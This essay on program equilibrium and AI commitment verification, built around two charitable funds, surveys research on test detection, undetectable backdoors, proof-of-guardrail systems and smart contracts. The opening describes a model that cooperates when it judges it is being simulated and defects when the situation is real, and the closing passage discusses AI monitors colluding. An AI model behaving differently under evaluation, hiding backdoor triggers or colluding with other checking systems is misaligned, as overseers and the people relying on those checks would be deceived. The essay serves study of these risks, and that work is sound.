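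Simulation also assumes that the opponent will act in reality as it did when simulated. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that 12 recent language models, shown a test and a real conversation, would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time. A model with this ability could cooperate when it judges that it is being simulated and defect when it judges that the situation is real. If it is right three quarters of the time in both cases, it earns about 1 + 3(0.75) − 0.25 = 3, the same as an honest cooperator, and if it is right more often than that, it earns more.

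The objection is weaker in a program game than in ordinary testing, where a model can detect tests because they differ from real use. In a program game, the input is the other player's program, and the simulating player can give the model exactly the text it will receive when it makes the real decision. If the model receives nothing else, it cannot distinguish the simulation from the real decision. The problem returns if the real decision also depends on live information, such as a bank's confirmation that the $10,000 has arrived, because the other fund would have to forge that convincingly in its simulation.

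### Models built to mislead their reader

The model's owner could also have planted a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the owner has chosen. A fund that runs the model on the exact final input would see the result, even if that input contains the trigger. A fund that relies on tests or on reading the weights could approve a model that defects when its owner later adds the trigger to the input. As with Thompson's compiler, nothing the fund inspected would look wrong.

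*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker can add a backdoor to any model such that someone who can only query the model has no efficient way to find even one input on which it differs from the original. This assumes secure digital signatures. Disclosing the weights helps against that attack, but it isn't enough for two simple kinds of model: those that use a technique called Random Fourier Features, and networks with a single hidden layer of random units. For these, the paper proves that no efficient method can distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one, even with all the weights and the training data. These proofs assume that certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard.

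Neither kind resembles a modern language model, and the 2022 work left open whether the result holds for networks in general. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) proved that it holds for any network that its owner has scrambled with a strong form of cryptographic obfuscation. This matters to companies that obfuscate their models to protect trade secrets. But in a program game, the other fund can refuse to deal with obfuscated code.

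In May 2026, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues moved closer to practice in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*. They planted backdoors in two modern types of image classifier, ResNet18 and the Vision Transformer. The triggers worked reliably, and accuracy on normal images hardly changed. None of the five defences they tried could neutralise the backdoor without making the model useless. They conjecture that the backdoors are undetectable but did not prove it, and a better detector could still refute them. They did not test language models.

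Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, reached a more hopeful result that October about attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. Such an attacker relies on the training process to learn the rule that separates triggers from normal inputs. If training can learn the rule from a certain number of labelled examples, a defender with that many examples can repeat the training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it this way. Consistent with this argument, Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

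This is consistent with the 2022 theorems, because the attackers and the defenders' tasks are different. The 2022 attackers control the training randomness or the weights themselves, and Kaneko explicitly excludes such attackers. The 2022 theorems are about detecting whether a backdoor exists, while Kaneko's defender reconstructs the trigger rule from examples of triggers already found.

The pessimistic results are more relevant to the two funds. Each fund controls its own model's training and can set the weights however it likes, so it isn't limited to poisoned labels. And in a game played once, the victim may lose the money the first time it sees a trigger. Kaneko's result is more useful to an honest fund that worries about outsiders tampering with its training data.

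It may be possible to remove a backdoor even if nobody can detect it. The simplest example in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) is a program that adds numbers modulo some n but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two answers. Each question looks random, so it probably avoids the bad inputs. Repeating the procedure and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely.

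They proved that similar methods remove backdoors from machine learning models without any access to the weights, but only when the correct answers nearly follow a linear function, a polynomial, or a function from a class that includes shallow decision trees. A fund might use such methods to clean a component whose task fits one of these patterns, such as estimating what a climate project will cost. The decision to cooperate is harder to clean because it has no correct answer independent of the model, and it is difficult to see which random questions could stand in for "what will you do when you meet this program?"

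## Binding a model to a policy without revealing or understanding all of it

Neither charitable fund can read the other's network well enough to be sure what it will do with the last $10,000, but they may not need to. In online discussion of the 2023 debate between Hotz and Yudkowsky, defenders of program equilibrium replied that the players can send representatives. Each network, or each human owner, submits a small, readable delegate program to make the decision on its behalf. The delegates read each other, so the networks and their owners can stay opaque. Formal company bylaws could serve the same purpose.

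This reply came with the reservation that the delegates' verdict matters only if everyone expects the owners to respect it. That depends on the owners' incentives, which the delegates' code does not show. A critic added that an owner could send a delegate that knows nothing of the owner's real plans, let it win the best terms available, and then break the deal.

### A ten-line program that holds the money

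Suppose each fund moves its $10,000 into an account that only its delegate can pay from. The two networks negotiate the delegate's text, and both funds then submit this program:

```
CLIMATE = "the climate project's account"
AMOUNT = 10000

def decide(my_code, other_code, my_town):
    # Cooperate only with an exact copy.
    if other_code == my_code:
        recipient = CLIMATE
    else:
        recipient = my_town
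    pay(recipient, AMOUNT)
```

The town's account is an input, not part of the text, so the two copies can be identical even though the towns differ. A stray space would still break the match, but the funds have agreed on one file and can copy it. If both submit it, each counts 40,000 units of good, while a fund that submits anything else counts at most 30,000.

The behaviour check now takes a minute, because the program has two cases and a reader can see what happens in each without knowing anything about the networks that agreed to the deal. The identity check is easier too. The program does no rounding, so anyone who reruns it gets exactly the same answer, and it is short enough to compile with several independent compilers, as in Wheeler's test. The funds still have to check the function that makes the payment and the bank's software behind it.

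Most of the difficulty is now in the binding check. The bank must obey only the delegate, and the payment must be final. If one fund's trustees can have the bank reverse the transfer after the other fund's money has gone, they can still spend their $10,000 on streets. A fund could get the same result by persuading the climate project to pass the money on to its town.

Promises not to do something are even harder to make binding. Suppose the funds also agree not to approach each other's largest donor. A delegate that controls the outgoing mail can refuse to send a letter, but the owner can secretly run a copy of the delegate's network on another computer and write to the donor from there. Attestation and proofs of inference can show which model produced a particular output, but they can't rule out another copy running elsewhere.

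*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result about this problem. If each player can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player prefers, programs cannot reward or punish the opponent's actual actions. If players also choose their programs without randomising, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game, so both players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An owner who can secretly undo its delegate's payment is in the same position.

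How serious this is depends on the players. Charities have banks, auditors and courts that can hold money and punish broken promises, so a delegate usefully adds to institutions that already work. The superintelligent systems that Hotz and Yudkowsky argued about might have no neutral party to hold anything, in which case readable delegates would help them little.

The same checks are necessary for safe Pareto improvements, which are agreements to change how delegates play so that no owner ends up worse off than under the original instructions. For example, two owners whose delegates might get into a ruinous lawsuit could tell both to use cheap arbitration with the same odds of winning, and otherwise to bargain as before. If one owner secretly keeps the old instructions, its delegate sues while the other's goes to arbitration. Each owner therefore needs to verify the other's delegate before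 changing its own.

### Putting a guardrail around a network

A ten-line program can compare two files but cannot judge whether a climate project is good. If the funds want a network to make that judgment, they can put a small program around it and prove that the small program ran.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system that lets users check that a secret AI agent's replies passed through a public guardrail. A guardrail is software that checks an agent's replies and actions and blocks those that break a rule. The developer first loads a public wrapper program, which contains the guardrail, into a trusted execution environment on Amazon's cloud. The environment measures the wrapper, and only then does the developer load the agent. Everything that enters or leaves the agent passes through the wrapper. For each reply,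 the environment signs a statement containing the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the user's message and the reply. The user checks the measurement against the public code and the hash against the conversation, which takes about 5 milliseconds.

A valid signed statement proves that this reply to this message came through this guardrail. Jin and colleagues made 210 attempts to alter the guardrail's code, the signed statement or the reply, and verification caught every one. Responses and checks took 34% longer on average. The machine cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or 18.5 times as much, mainly because the guardrail and all its supporting software have to fit in memory. Neither the delay nor the expense matters much for a $10,000 donation.

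But the researchers warn against treating this as proof of safety. Llama Guard 3, one of the two guardrails they tested, caught only 54% of unsafe content. Because the guardrail has to be public, a malicious developer can test ways around it until one works. An agent that can run commands inside the protected environment might bypass it. Their setup also calls outside companies' models over the internet, including Llama Guard, so the user has to trust those companies to run the right model.

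A guardrail can be much more reliable if its rule is exact. Recognising unsafe advice takes judgement, but blocking payments to accounts that aren't on a list takes only a comparison. The funds could let a network choose among ten climate projects while a guardrail blocks all other payments. The network might still choose a bad project, but it could not spend the money on streets. The bank would also have to reject any instruction that had not come through the guardrail.

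### Enforcement by smart contract

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly. It can hold money, and because those computers all run its published code, no single owner can replace or stop it. For the two funds, a contract could be even simpler than the delegates. Each fund deposits $10,000 by a deadline. If both deposits arrive, the contract sends them to the climate project, and if only one arrives, it returns the money. A fund that deposits loses nothing if the other doesn't, and values the outcome at 40,000 instead of 30,000 if the other does. The only code either fund has to read is the contract's.

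*Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes problems with such contracts when large sums are at stake. Whoever decides the order of transactions can simulate the pending ones and insert its own just before or after them to make a profit. One player can pose as many players. A contract also acts on its inputs even if they are false. Timing is not a problem for the funds' contract, because nobody gains by going last, but the contract cannot check whether the climate project does any work.

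Running a large network inside a contract is impractical, since every participating computer would have to repeat the work. The contract could instead check a proof that the committed network made a certain decision. Sun and colleagues reported in 2023 that such proofs had been produced for models up to the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Newer provers handle far larger models, although a 19 MB proof is large for a blockchain. Most real systems took the cheaper approach of monitoring the players and penalising cheating afterwards. That is a poor defence when a rare opportunity to cheat is very lucrative, because a $20,000 deposit will not deter someone who stands to gain $1 million.

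### Inspecting code without seeing it

Delegates partly address Hotz's complaint that source code is the last thing a negotiator wants to hand over. A delegate reveals one decision rule, while the network and its other plans stay private. But the rule itself can be sensitive. A system that gives in to very large threats is better off if everyone believes it never gives in, because an opponent who learns its threshold can make a threat just above it.

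DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe a case in which the danger of disclosing information leads to war. Two countries dispute a territory. One has a strong army, but its rival thinks the army is probably weak and offers only a small share of the territory. The strong country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences, which the rival could then attack. So it refuses inspections, the rival doesn't improve the offer, and they fight.

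DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy is a program that discloses private information only to programs it recognises, which have already committed to how they will use it. Before learning where the weak point was, for example, the rival's program would commit to a fair division and to not attacking. They prove that players with such programs can reach any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could expect if the others punished it. This answers the objection in theory, but it relies heavily on the binding check, and they say current systems lack the necessary abilities.

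Player A could also try to convince its opponent, player B, that A's code is trustworthy by letting B test the code without reading it. This approach uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run a program on encrypted data and get an encrypted result without decrypting anything.

1. A encrypts its source code with its own key and sends it to B.
2. B runs a test on the encrypted code. The test produces 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails, and signs the answer with B's secret signing key. All this happens under encryption, so B sees neither the code nor the answer.
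3. A decrypts the result, checks that it is only a signed 1 or 0, and sends it back.
4. B verifies the signature. A cannot forge it, so the answer must have come from B's test.

The protocol has two acknowledged gaps. First, A sees the result of B's test but not which test B ran, so B can extract any one bit of information, such as whether A would give in to a particular threat. To prevent this, B would have to prove which test it ran. Second, B can't verify that A actually runs the code it encrypted. A could address this by proving that the encrypted file matches a published hash, and later proving that its decision came from that file. These proofs would add to the computation required for homomorphic encryption, which is already impractical for large programs.

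B's test must also be able to identify trustworthy code, which is realistic for a ten-line delegate. For a large network, B would face the usual difficulties of understanding weights, and the weights would also be encrypted.

A version that needs less computation puts copies of both players in a sealed computer, where they examine each other for a few hours. Each copy may report only "deal", "no deal" or "maybe" to its owner, and the computer then deletes everything else. This avoids homomorphic encryption but needs a trusted execution environment, so it has all the weaknesses of such hardware.

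### How much cooperation partial information allows

Researchers have begun to measure how well programs cooperate when they see only a summary of each other or read each other imperfectly. All the experiments below assume that the identity check succeeded.

Oesterheld and four colleagues reduce the information to a single number in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023). In their simplest example, each player submits a threshold θ and cooperates if the measured difference between the two programs is at most θ. The measured difference is |θ₁ − θ₂| + Z, where Z is random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. With the payoffs used earlier, it is an equilibrium for both players to choose θ = 1, in which case both always cooperate and earn 3. Suppose one player lowers its threshold by a small amount d. Both measurements rise by d, so the opponent defects with probability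 d and the cheat with probability 2d. The cheat earns

3(1 − d) + 2d = 3 − d,

which is less than before. Cheating makes the programs less alike, and the opponent's reaction costs the cheat more than its own extra defections bring in.

They also prove that a suitable score can sustain the same cooperative outcomes as full transparency, even if the score can only be 0 or 1. But the score in the proof indicates whether both players submitted the agreed programs, so whoever computes it has already done the difficult part, which is checking the programs. In practice, a mediator with access to both models might do this.

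The same paper tests the idea on neural networks in a more complicated dilemma, where full cooperation scores −1 and mutual defection −5. The networks first trained to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents, and then trained against each other. They reached partial cooperation in 26 of 28 runs, with an average score of about −2.77. Without the first phase, they generally defected. Even the successful networks quickly became less cooperative once they began training against each other.

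Language models can often predict what a program will do by reading its code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave several models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini from 2025, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when the researchers replaced the names in the code with random strings. Code can also mislead its readers. One model that was instructed to deceive planned to hide a search through future moves behind a decoy function and a comment calling it a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". But overall, the deceptive players did not score much better than their opponents.

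In a further experiment, the model DeepSeek-V3 wrote pairs of programs meant to cooperate with opponents whose code was similar. It wrote the two programs in each pair independently, so exact matching would almost certainly have failed. Over ten games of 20 rounds each, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. It is unclear how much of this cooperation came from reading code, because the instructions suggested falling back on a strategy such as copying the opponent's last move if the comparison was inconclusive. Such a strategy can sustain cooperation in a repeated game without access to code.

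In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), players write their strategies in ordinary English instead of code. A language model reads two strategies and follows the first to decide whether that strategy's player shares a sum equally or keeps it all. The model carries out every strategy as written, so the experiment also assumes the binding check. Of nine strategies, the best was to share only with those who would share in return. Always sharing came eighth, and always keeping the money came last. The payoffs favour this result, because receiving a share is worth about five times what giving one costs. Glass also describes a less encouraging tournament from 2013, in which programs received each other's source code and the top three ignored it and played at random.

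Duclaux and colleagues directly vary how much information eight simple programs receive about their opponents in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program receives a probability for each of the eight programs it might be facing, rather than its opponent's code. It cooperates if the probabilities of the programs it would cooperate with add up to at least α, its level of caution. Transparency runs from 0, where the probabilities carry no information about the opponent, to 1, where they identify it exactly.

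At α = 0.8 and transparency 0.47, both players defect in every equilibrium. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and in simulations where successful programs spread, every population reaches it. Less cautious programs can cooperate at lower transparency. At α = 0.5, transparency of 0.14 is enough if the probabilities reflect how programs behave, and 0.07 is enough if they reflect the text of the code. At α = 1, cooperation requires full transparency.

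These figures apply to eight toy programs and would differ for neural networks. The single sharp threshold also depends on an unproved assumption about the length of certain proofs, although high transparency still leads to full cooperation under the opposite assumption. Duclaux and colleagues do not see more cooperation as necessarily good, because in their main application the players are AI systems meant to check each other, and cooperation between them means collusion against the people relying on those checks. They therefore suggest that designers control how much such systems can learn about one another.
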